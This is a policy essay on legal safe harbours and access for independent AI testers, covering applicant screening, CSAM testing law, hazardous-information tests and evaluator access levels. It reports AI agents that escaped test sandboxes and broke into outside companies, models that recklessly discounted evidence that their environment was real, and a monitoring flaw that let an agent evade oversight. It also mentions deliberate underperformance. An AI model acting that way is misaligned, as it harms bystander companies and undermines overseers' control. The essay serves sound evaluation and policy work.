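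### Screening when few applicants are researchers

Even a fairly accurate check can admit mostly pretenders if real researchers are rare among applicants. Suppose 10,000 accounts seek an exemption from automatic suspension, and 500 of them belong to researchers. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

| Check | Researchers admitted | Others admitted | Share of those admitted who are researchers |
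|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of researchers and 10% of others | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Accepts 90% of researchers and 1% of others | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| Accepts 60% of researchers and 1% of others | 300 | 95 | 76% |
| Requires applicants to pass two independent 90%/10% checks | 405 | 95 | 81% |

Before any check, there are 19 other accounts for every researcher. The first check is nine times as likely to accept a researcher as anyone else, so the odds become 9 to 19, and researchers make up 32 per cent of accepted accounts. Cutting wrongful acceptance to 1 per cent would make the check ninety times as likely to accept a researcher, raising the odds to 90 to 19 and the researchers' share to 83 per cent. Accepting all 500 researchers without reducing wrongful acceptance would raise their share only to 34 per cent.

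The third row shows that if the developer cuts wrongful acceptance to 1 per cent by demanding a university post and a long publication record, it may turn away 200 of the 500 researchers. Combining two ordinary checks does better on these numbers, but only if they fail independently. A thief with a stolen university login would pass both an affiliation check and an email address check.

Pretenders can also apply repeatedly. One with a 1 per cent chance of acceptance per attempt has a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once in 100 separate attempts. If a copying campaign put 24,000 accounts through the strict check in the second row, about 240 would pass, and the researchers' share would fall from 83 to 57 per cent. A developer would therefore do better to admit people whose identity it has checked, and limit each to a declared set of accounts, than to judge every account separately.

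Not all of the 9,500 people in the second group are dangerous, and many might be ordinary customers who dislike having a chatbot refuse them. Admitting 950 such people does little harm if the exemption only spares them an automatic ban, but it might do a great deal of harm if the exemption removed the safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

### Why a court faces less of this problem

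Few people would claim a safe harbour as a defence in court, because it comes up only when a developer has sued somebody or a prosecutor has brought charges, which is rare for AI testing. Anyone who uses the defence has to appear under their own name and open their records to the other side, and an anonymous attacker would usually rather abandon the account than do that.

The court also has far more evidence about each person. If most defendants who called themselves researchers were lying, a sensible judge would start out sceptical, just as a developer should when most applicants are pretenders. But the judge can spend weeks on one defendant's prompts, messages and payments, and strong evidence about that person can outweigh the initial doubt. A developer checking 10,000 forms cannot examine each applicant this closely.

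Wrongly granting access in advance is also riskier than wrongly accepting a defence in court, because a pretender can start misusing the access the same day. By the time a court hears a defence, the test is over. If the judge wrongly accepts the defence, the developer loses its claim for that conduct but does not have to restore the person's access. A legal safe harbour can therefore define research more broadly than an exemption that gives people access before anyone has seen what they do.

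Suspending an account falls between these cases. The developer already has logs of what the user did, but it may have to act before the user can explain herself.

### Who should decide

Five kinds of judge could decide who counts as a researcher. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the 30 days that Longpre and colleagues suggest for appeals.

| Judge | Speed | Likely bias | Burden of proof | Appeal |
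|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at its sole discretion | Minutes to days | Against critics and competitors | In practice on the tester, with no fixed standard | Only if the developer offers one |
| University or non-profit acting for the developer | Days to weeks | Towards people it knows, and against risky projects | On the applicant, before she starts | To an impartial reviewer, in about 30 days |
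| Independent panel | Weeks | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Its rules can divide the burden | To a court, if the law or the contract allows |
| Regulator | Months | Towards established institutions and official priorities | On the applicant | Usually to a court |
| Court | Months to years | Little direct interest, but favours whoever can afford the case | On the tester, once the developer has shown a breach | To a higher court |

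**The developer.** In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, as Longpre and colleagues complained. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 still made its promise not to sue depend on its own judgement of good faith, which HackerOne's standard text rules out. This weakens the promise considerably, because a tester who relied on it in court might have to show that Anthropic had been dishonest or unreasonable in judging her, which is much harder than showing that she had acted in good faith.

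The developer has the best case for acting first, because it can compare thousands of accounts and stop one within minutes. According to Anthropic, the Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If the company had needed a panel's permission to intervene, and the panel had taken 30 days, the campaign could have collected almost 90 million more at that rate. This is a good argument for letting developers suspend accounts quickly, but it does not justify giving them the final decision on whether a suspension was right.

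A university or non-profit could decide who counts as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues cite the University of Michigan as a precedent for their system of researcher keys, because it has acted as an intermediary between researchers and Meta's social media data. A university knows its own staff better than a developer does, and it has no product to defend. But if it had to answer for any misuse of its keys, it would have a reason to refuse awkward projects, and it might see little reason to vouch for a stranger. Longpre and colleagues also concede that developers could pick only a handful of partners or leave out the more critical ones.

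These keys would attract thieves. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracked broke into an AI vendor's automated evaluation system and stole the vendor's keys to several developers' models. The same operation then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying and failing to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Any university that held researchers' keys would have to defend them against similar attacks.

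An independent panel could hear both sides and see the developer's evidence in confidence, since a rival that learned how Anthropic had caught it would avoid the same mistake next time. Longpre and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal from a Stanford research centre for a board to review requests for deeper access to models. It would be hard to find members who understand the work and do not depend on developers for their income. A panel that developers paid directly and could replace at will would be little better than letting the developers decide.

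Regulators are well placed to approve people in advance for dangerous kinds of access, as the EU's vetting of researchers who want platform data shows, but they are too slow to handle ordinary suspensions. If a student's account were closed mid-project, the student would probably graduate before the agency finished its inquiry.

**A court** can order a developer to produce its logs and can question its staff under oath. Other researchers can also learn from its published rulings what the law protects. But litigation is expensive, which makes it a poor remedy for a closed account, and many testers' disputes would never reach a court. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with individual users to private arbitration, which sets no binding precedent and usually allows appeals only on narrow grounds. A statutory safe harbour would therefore have to bind arbitrators as well as judges.

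Whoever decides, the burden of proof should probably shift during the case. The tester should first produce the evidence she controls, which is her records, any report she made and a statement of what she was looking for. If this evidence is credible, the developer should then have to show that the tester was copying the model, extorting someone or attacking a third party. The tester cannot easily prove that she never meant to sell anything, whereas the developer has the full logs and can compare her account with other users' accounts.

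A well-organised rival could also produce credible paperwork, but developers could still offer evidence against it at the next stage. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the lab and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Evidence of that kind, if it held up, would easily meet the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If a developer had only a vague suspicion, the tester should win.

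These judges can share the work. A developer could suspend an account at once if it gave its reasons, and an independent panel could confirm or reverse the decision within 30 days. Courts would decide legal liability. An honest tester might still lose a month, which could ruin a study of how a model behaves before an election. The developer should therefore have to restore her access if the panel misses its deadline. To stop a copying campaign from flooding the panel with 24,000 appeals, only people who have proved their identity should be able to appeal, and each should get one appeal however many accounts they hold.

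## Tests that produce illegal material or reach other people's systems

A tester acting in good faith can still commit a crime or hurt somebody. She may make an illegal image, obtain instructions for a weapon, or lose control of an AI agent that then breaks into a stranger's computers. Good faith is fairly easy to accept as an excuse for breaking a developer's terms, since usually only the developer has a right to complain. It is harder to accept when the law bans the result whatever its purpose, or when the person harmed had nothing to do with the test.

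### Sexual images of children in US law

No US federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether a model will produce sexual images of children, as Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Such images are generally illegal even when AI-generated, so a tester may commit a crime by proving that a safeguard fails. The federal government authorises only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children to handle the material.

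There are good reasons for a strict rule. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that offenders often use AI to depict real children, including known victims, and use the images for grooming and blackmail. A leaked test image could harm the child it resembled even if the tester meant well. An exemption that depended only on purpose would also let any offender use safety testing as an excuse.

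Testers can try to avoid making the images by looking for the separate abilities a model would need. Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can combine the two. A developer might therefore remove one from the training data, but this may not be enough. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had removed about 94 per cent of the examples of a concept such as children from a model's training data. In preliminary results, the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. Checking the training data is therefore a poor substitute for testing the finished model.

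The law has held back some of this work. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said his colleagues would do more red teaming themselves if they could tell which parts of it were legally risky. Instead, they rely on partners who are authorised to store and review the material, and have to wait for feedback. The Register of Copyrights found no example this concrete when she considered section 1201 in 2024.

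Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who co-wrote a 2025 report on the problem, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for these tests. The Justice Department could also promise publicly not to prosecute, as it did for security research in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either. Companies could make private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn doubts this would work on a large scale.

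Riana Pfefferkorn returned to the subject in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of people without their consent. Her Stanford HAI profile page lists a *New York Times* article in which she called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that companies avoid rigorous testing partly because the law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users.

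Pfefferkorn suggests that Congress could limit immunity to a developer's employees and contractors, to keep out people who only pretend to be testers. The developer would then know who its testers were and could answer for them, but the rule would exclude every independent tester. A charity that suspected a developer of neglecting the problem could test the model only if that developer hired the charity.

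The restriction might also make the bill harder to pass. Pfefferkorn has met resistance in Washington from people who think protecting testers helps large technology companies that ought to be punished. A bill that also protected child-safety charities would be less open to that complaint.

Some states have created their own protections. Arkansas's law on possessing child sexual abuse material has an exception for adversarial testing, but a state exception doesn't protect testers from stricter federal law. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks states to allow a good-faith safe harbour for work to prevent this material, which wouldn't protect against federal law either.

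### Britain's authorised testers

On 12 November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise testers in advance. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives the examples of AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds child abuse images online and has them removed.

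The bill already contained a power to authorise tests for child abuse images, and the amendment extended it to tests for extreme pornography, intimate images of adults who have not consented, and advice on grooming (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The Home Office minister David Hanson told the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

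The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence to certain crimes. The defence can cover testing whether a technology could help someone create prohibited material, and investigating whether somebody built or adapted it for that purpose. Section 112 lists the crimes, which include making or possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing an AI model built to generate them, and creating fake intimate images of adults.

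The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine, and let ministers suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards that protect sensitive data, prevent illegal content from leaking and support the wellbeing of the people who do the testing.

The power to make regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers write the regulations and Parliament approves them. Ministers do not appear to have made any yet. *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF, warns that much of the Act still depends on further steps of this kind. In July, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) still marked the new offence of making or possessing an image generator for child abuse material as not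 in force in England and Wales.

Section 111 is open to more people than the announcement suggests. It refers simply to "persons" whom the Secretary of State authorises, so a university researcher or a journalist could in principle apply. But the section sets no criteria for choosing among applicants and mentions no appeal for those rejected. It also lets ministers charge fees to recover their costs, and a small charity might be unable to afford a fee that a developer would hardly notice.

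The defence applies only to crimes, so an authorised charity that jailbroke a commercial image generator could still lose its account. Parliament would need a separate rule to prevent that. Without one, the scheme works best for developers who test their own models and for outsiders who test models they can download.

The scheme also allows tests without requiring them. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a parliamentarian asked about a legal duty to test in January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that "no option is off the table".

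A permit does not help people who produce such an image by accident. Someone who tests an image generator for racial bias might get an illegal picture from a harmless prompt, and would have had no reason to apply for a permit. British law already allows for some accidents. The Act's new Scottish offence of possessing guidance on abusing children, for example, excuses a person who received such guidance without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A safe harbour could apply a similar rule to illegal output that a tester did not seek, provided she stopped, reported it at once and kept no copy.

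### Information about weapons and cyberattacks

Instructions for a weapon are easier to deal with than an illegal image because they are usually harmless unless someone other than the tester gets them. The rules can therefore focus on where the test takes place, how the tester stores the answers and what she publishes.

The case for a licensed setting is strongest when the developer has removed a model's safeguards, because a complete set of answers from such a model could serve as a manual for an attacker. METR, which evaluates leading AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, are among the outside groups that have already tested such models. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators have mostly worked remotely. They argue that working in the developer's offices would be more secure, because the developer could supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated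 projects and limit what they take out of the building.

Charnock and colleagues proposed these measures mainly to protect trade secrets, but they would also suit dangerous answers. A government licence could require similar precautions from a university laboratory that no developer controls. The licence might name the people allowed to see the answers, require them to store the answers on computers without an internet connection, and set a date for destroying them. The laboratory could then publish a model's score, such as 40 out of 50 expert questions answered correctly, without printing any of the answers.

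Other scientists could not easily check that result. If a developer says its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, and the only licensed team agrees, outsiders cannot tell whether the questions were too easy. Longpre and colleagues found that when researchers are too cautious about sharing their work, it is often isolated, harder to reproduce or released late, especially when the findings are sensitive. This was already happening without a licensing scheme, because researchers had no clear guidance on what they could publish.

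Secrecy can also protect a developer from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer only a narrow right to remove sensitive information from a report. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the missing parts mattered to the conclusions. Readers would then know if something important was missing, but they could not check it.

Letting a second licensed team repeat the test with the unpublished questions would help more. The two teams might share blind spots, since so few people do this work, but they would probably catch each other's ordinary mistakes. They would need the same version of the model. Longpre and colleagues list access to an unchanging model among the things researchers need and developers rarely provide.

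The usual 90-day wait before publication suits software flaws, which a company can fix, but a recipe for a toxin stays dangerous however long the tester waits. She should never publish the recipe, but once the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced it, she can publish the jailbreak, unless it still works on other companies' models.

Requiring a licence from everyone who tests a public chatbot would be unreasonable, because a tester often can't know that a prompt will produce something dangerous until she tries it. Under Longpre and colleagues' draft, a tester who comes across other people's data must stop, report it and delete her copies. A similar rule would suit hazardous answers. The tester could stop once she had enough to show the flaw, keep the answer secure until the developer confirmed the flaw, and then delete it. The law should list the subjects this rule covers, since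 few testers can judge for themselves whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several developers lost control of AI agents during tests. An agent is an AI system that can take actions on a computer, such as running programs.

In one case, OpenAI models got round the limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating what the models had done. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material to review that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

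Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the environment was real.

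Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed one, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that it affected three companies.

These developers were testing their own models, so a safe harbour for independent research would not have covered them. But an outsider who gave an AI agent hacking tools could make the same mistakes, and would probably have fewer colleagues to notice them. The developer's permission would not solve the problem, because OpenAI cannot authorise anyone to enter Hugging Face's systems, just as Anthropic could not authorise Cathedral to test its suppliers' software.

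### Whether the tester took enough care

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional unauthorised access. Suppose a tester tells an agent to attack a practice server, and the agent leaves that server and enters a real company's network. She probably did not intend to enter the network, so she already has a good defence, although courts have rarely decided how the Act applies to agents. Her position is much worse if she saw the agent leave the practice server and let it continue.

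A safe harbour could remove the remaining doubt for testers who had isolated the test properly. Someone who types prompts into a chatbot that can only reply has nothing to isolate. Someone who gives an agent the means to damage other computers should have to

- block the agent's outside connections, apart from any that the test needs;
- check before starting that the block works;
- watch the test and be able to stop it;
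- tell any affected company immediately if the agent gets out.

A tester can plan for all four before she starts. The Anthropic cases show why she should not rely on telling a model that its environment is simulated. Checking the connection beforehand would probably have revealed the misconfiguration, so a tester who skips that check should lose her protection.

OpenAI's case is harder, because the models got round the restrictions it had placed on their access. If every escape counted as proof of carelessness, the safe harbour would not protect the researchers who needed it. A court should therefore ask whether the precautions were reasonable when the test began. The Justice Department's definition is similar, since it depends on how the researcher designed her work to avoid harm.

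What counts as reasonable has changed since the summer, because four leading developers have confirmed break-ins. Anyone who tests a capable agent now has to plan for an escape. Previously, a tester might have said that nobody expected a model to get through a restricted connection and attack a real company.

### Who should pay the victim

If an agent enters a company's systems, the company may have to rebuild servers, hire investigators and warn its customers, whether the agent's operator was a criminal or a careful scientist. The company did not agree to the test and usually had no chance to prepare for it, so it should not have to bear the cost of somebody else's research.

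A developer's promise cannot affect the victim's right to sue. Congress could take that right away, but this would be hard to justify, because research on dangerous agents benefits the public and the developers, while whichever company the agent happened to attack would bear the losses.

The victim may recover nothing even if it is left free to sue. Its civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could fail, as a prosecution could, because the tester did not intend the access. The victim would then have to show that the tester was negligent, and many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A negligence claim would also fail if the tester had taken every reasonable precaution.

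Proving what happened would also be difficult. METR and Redwood Research could not examine some of the relevant data even while working inside OpenAI, and a victim investigating from outside would have access to much less. Anyone who wants safe harbour protection should therefore have to keep complete logs of such tests and give the affected company the parts that concern it.

The developer should sometimes pay part of the damages. An independent tester controls the network around an agent, but the developer trained the model and may know much more about what it is likely to do. A developer that knew its model tended to get round restrictions and did not warn the tester should pay most of the damages. The victim should be able to sue either of them and leave them to divide the cost.

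The main argument against civil liability is that one accident could ruin a student or a small non-profit, and this fear would leave agent testing to large companies. The worry is reasonable, and a judgment that a student cannot pay does not help the victim. Universities could insure their researchers, and tests with powerful hacking tools could require insurance. Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund, financed by developers, to support independent evaluation. It could be extended to compensate victims when a careful tester's agent escapes.

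### Exclusion, permits or civil liability

A legislature could exclude dangerous acts from the safe harbour, allow them only with a permit, or excuse the crime while letting victims sue. These approaches work differently for the three kinds of test.

| Legal answer | Sexual images of children | Hazardous information | Break-ins to outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the act | Gives offenders no excuse, but leaves honest testers open to prosecution | Removes protection when a jailbreak unexpectedly works | Treats a careful tester's accident like an attack |
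| Require an advance permit | Suits planned tests by a few organisations | Suits models without safeguards, but is too slow for public chatbots | Lets an official check the isolation, but cannot replace the victim's consent |
| Excuse the crime but keep civil liability | Gives offenders an excuse, and money cannot undo a leak | Helps little, because victims could rarely trace an attack to a test | Spares a careful tester and lets the victim seek compensation |

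Excluding such tests from a safe harbour is the easiest rule to write and enforce, and US federal law takes roughly this approach to sexual images of children. But exclusion stops honest people from testing while offenders continue to experiment. The Internet Watch Foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024, although the number of images and videos fell slightly.

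Permits are the better answer for deliberate tests of this kind, because few organisations are qualified, they can plan their work, and the public has a strong interest in knowing who holds the images. The British government announced its permit scheme in November 2025, but no tester appears to have a permit yet. A law that requires permits should therefore set deadlines for the first regulations and for each decision, and let rejected applicants appeal to someone other than the minister who refused them. It should also let independent charities apply without the developer's support. Pfefferkorn's limit to employees and contractors would prevent this.

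Permits would be less useful for tests of AI agents. An official could inspect a test's isolation and perhaps find a misconfigured connection, but thousands of people now run agents, and few tests are dangerous enough to justify an inspection. Removing criminal liability but keeping civil liability gives testers a reason to take precautions without making them wait for approval.

That excuse should cover only accidents. A tester may want to send an agent into a real company's network on purpose, because a practice server is less realistic. She should get that company's permission first. If it refuses and she runs the test anyway, her good faith towards the AI developer should not protect her.

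## How much access to the model protection should bring

A waiver, a permit or a defence in court can protect a tester from punishment, but none of them gives her more access to the model. Supporters of safe harbours disagree about whether the law should also require developers to open their systems to outsiders.

### What a protected customer still can't find out

Suppose a tester with complete immunity asks a public chatbot 500 times for help making a toxin, and it refuses every time. She can't tell from the refusals whether the model is incapable of helping, is capable but trained to refuse, or is behind a separate filter that blocks her requests. The difference matters because someone who stole the model could leave out the filter and train away the refusals.

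She may also hit a rate limit before she has asked enough questions for a reliable result. And she can't start until the product is on sale, so if it is dangerous, other customers already have it.

Some risks never appear in the public product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers often use a model internally long before they release it. The danger then depends partly on whether staff monitor what the model does and how they react, which outside researchers can't learn by prompting the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

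Immunity would still help researchers study many questions. Reid Southen, Kevin Liu and Kevin Roose all made their discoveries with ordinary prompts. But a law that offered only immunity would favour research into a product's outputs over research into what the model can do or how the company controls it.

### What each level of access reveals and risks

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels for outside evaluators. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to do the work. An ordinary customer gets less than the lowest level provides.

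| Access | What the tester gets | What she can learn | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Ordinary queries after release | Faults that any customer might meet | Little that customers could not already reach |
| Level 1 | Queries before release; versions without refusal training or filters; the model's written reasoning; an outline of its training data and safeguards | Whether the model lacks an ability or only refuses to show it; obvious flaws | Misuse of a model without safeguards |
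| Level 2 | Also further training on her own data; the probability the model gave each word; the filters' responses; how the developer ran its own tests | A firmer estimate of the most the model can do; some hidden behaviour | The model's size and design; ways to beat its filters |
| Level 3 | Also the model's internal activity; the filters themselves; details of the training data; full internal test reports | Abilities that do not show in its answers; whether the developer's own tests were sound | Training methods and possibly parts of the model itself |

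At level 1, the tester with the toxin question could switch off the filter and use a version of the model that had never learned to refuse. If it still gave useless answers, she would have better evidence that it lacked the knowledge, though she might have asked badly. At level 2, she could train it on chemistry examples to draw out what it knew. She could also see how close it came to giving a dangerous answer, instead of asking thousands of times to see whether it gave one. At level 3, she could look inside the model for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

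The case for level 3 rests mostly on research with models anyone can download. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried the same methods on a closed commercial model. They considered level 2 clearly feasible, because developers can offer most of it online while keeping the model on their own servers.

Time can limit an evaluator as much as access does. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, an evaluator would barely have time to read full internal test reports, let alone follow up on them.

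The EU code already combines protection with some access. Developers that sign it promise not to retaliate against the evaluators they admit, and they must let those evaluators study the least safeguarded versions of released models, along with the models' written reasoning. An American law that only barred lawsuits would give testers much less.

A higher level of access is not always more dangerous to the public. A model without refusals or filters, available at level 1, would probably be more useful to a criminal than the word probabilities available at level 2. Those probabilities mainly threaten the developer's trade secrets, because a competitor could use them to work out the model's size and design. A law that reserved strict vetting for level 3 would therefore protect companies' secrets better than it protected the public. The law should require vetting for anyone who gets a model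 without safeguards, and rely more on confidentiality agreements and technical controls where the main risk is commercial.

### How much access changes what an audit can detect

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared how much an audit improves when the auditor has deeper access to the model, more queries or more computing power. As the auditor, they used a small neural network, which they call a probe, and trained it to answer an audit question from the information they gave it. They first gave it only the model's answers, then added the model's confidence in those answers, and then added its internal layers (the successive stages of calculation between question and answer), starting with the last. They ran each combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times and scored the results against the known truth.

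The first task used 1,650 small models built for the purpose. The probe estimated the gap, from 0 to 1, between each model's average predictions for two groups. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because an auditor who collects enough of a model's answers can measure the unfairness from them.

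A researcher who wanted to repeat Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove's study of hiring websites on a hiring model would probably gain more from permission to send thousands of scripted queries than from access to the model's internal layers. A developer could therefore give her most of what she needs for research on bias by promising not to sue her and not to block or slow her account.

The second task was to detect cheating by the developer. For half the queries, the researchers secretly replaced a model's answer with its answer to a different query. They scored the probe by how often it rated a swapped answer as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With answers alone, the probe scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries it had. Confidence scores added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer 0.06 and the first internal layer 0.05,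 while the middle layer added almost nothing. Even with everything visible, the probe averaged only about 0.7.

A promise of immunity would not help an outside researcher find out whether a developer was giving known testers specially chosen answers. She would have to see inside the model or test it without the developer recognising her. A determined developer might forge the model's internal layers too, though Goyal et al. would be right to expect that to be harder than changing an answer.

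The third task used four downloadable language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to recognise lies that the models had been told to tell. Access to one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers, 0.92 with one layer and only 100 conversations, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 conversations. A developer unwilling to reveal a whole model could therefore give an auditor access to a single layer and still provide most of the benefit.

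But the probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds, and on one kind it was close to chance. More data sometimes made this worse, perhaps because the probe had fitted quirks of its training examples. An auditor looking for deception in a new commercial model would not know what sort of lie to expect, so the lower figure better indicates her chances of detecting it.

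Two of the three tasks used tiny models that have little in common with ChatGPT, and none measured dangerous abilities or a company's internal controls. The results can still inform a law, because they show that one level of access will not suit every test. Goyal and colleagues recommend setting access, queries and computing power together for each kind of audit.

### METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

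An embedded assessment can go further than any of the three levels, because the evaluators also have access to live systems, internal records and staff. In the first such assessment, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking Anthropic's agent monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report in a separate paper on embedded assessments that one flaw let an agent escape monitoring almost entirely, because changing a single setting made its activity look like traffic that the monitors did not cover. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and even an outsider with immunity from every relevant law would have had almost no chance of finding it.

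METR saw only part of Anthropic's monitoring system, and its assessment was not a general inspection of the company's safety practices. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, but METR's public report describes no formal procedure for escalating a problem if the company declined to fix it.

METR included the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covers Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report omits some supporting context without marking each omission. METR states that, apart from redactions it points out, nothing omitted was important to its conclusions.

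Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in, working from seven questions they had agreed on with the company beforehand. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company allowed two more visits to clear up problems in early versions of their report. They could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data they were reading, and they requested a fuller set of the agents' transcripts.

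OpenAI withheld the main model and direct access to the infrastructure data, and it could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except an agreed description of the work and its terms. METR's employee at Anthropic had been able to attack a working system and see what happened, whereas the team at OpenAI mainly had to reconstruct past events from records the company supplied. According to Goyal and colleagues, the OpenAI investigation is the only external one of the incident, so nobody else has filled the gaps.

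### What the chief executives promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

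Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues cite the partnership as an example of evaluation that the developer commissions and pays for, which can create a conflict of interest.

METR also returned to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR supplied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times, and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The study was much larger than the March pilot, but it began before Amodei made his promise and ended after eleven weeks, so it was not the ongoing presence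 he described.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz worries that the company is retreating from that promise, but hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access.

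Assessors have their own reasons to insist on more access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

### The terms that connect access with protection

An embedded evaluator usually works under a contract, which can contain its own safe harbour. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing within an agreed scope, or over findings that the evaluator reports through the agreed process. The contract would specify which activities the promise covers and when the promise ends.

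The scope of an evaluator's permission determines both what she can see and whether she is protected. An evaluator with permission to test one monitoring system might discover that it relies on another she has no permission to touch. She could lose her protection if she investigates the second system, but could miss the most important flaw if she doesn't. Charnock and colleagues would let her request further access and require the developer to give a specific reason for any refusal. A good contract would also set a short deadline for the developer's reply.

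In return, she would accept security duties that would be excessive for someone testing a public chatbot. She might have to use a company laptop, let the developer log what she opened, and leave her notes in the building. The contract could also require her to wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners already face a one-year ban on paid work for banks they have supervised.

Liability cover has to deal with legal demands from third parties as well as the developer's own claims. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a lawsuit could expose an AI evaluator's report in the same way. The evaluator could promise to tell the developer about such a demand, where the law allows it, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential. The contract should also preserve any right she has to report wrongdoing to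 the authorities.

Charnock and colleagues favour a narrow, time-limited right of redaction. Amodei has proposed that developers could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. These limits are sensible, but "commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal at a company whose most valuable secrets concern how it builds and controls its models.

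Some contracts might include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings and disclose only that an assessment took place. This could persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company keep unfavourable findings secret while telling customers that outsiders had examined its systems. A law that rewards companies for hosting evaluators should therefore not count assessments with such a clause.

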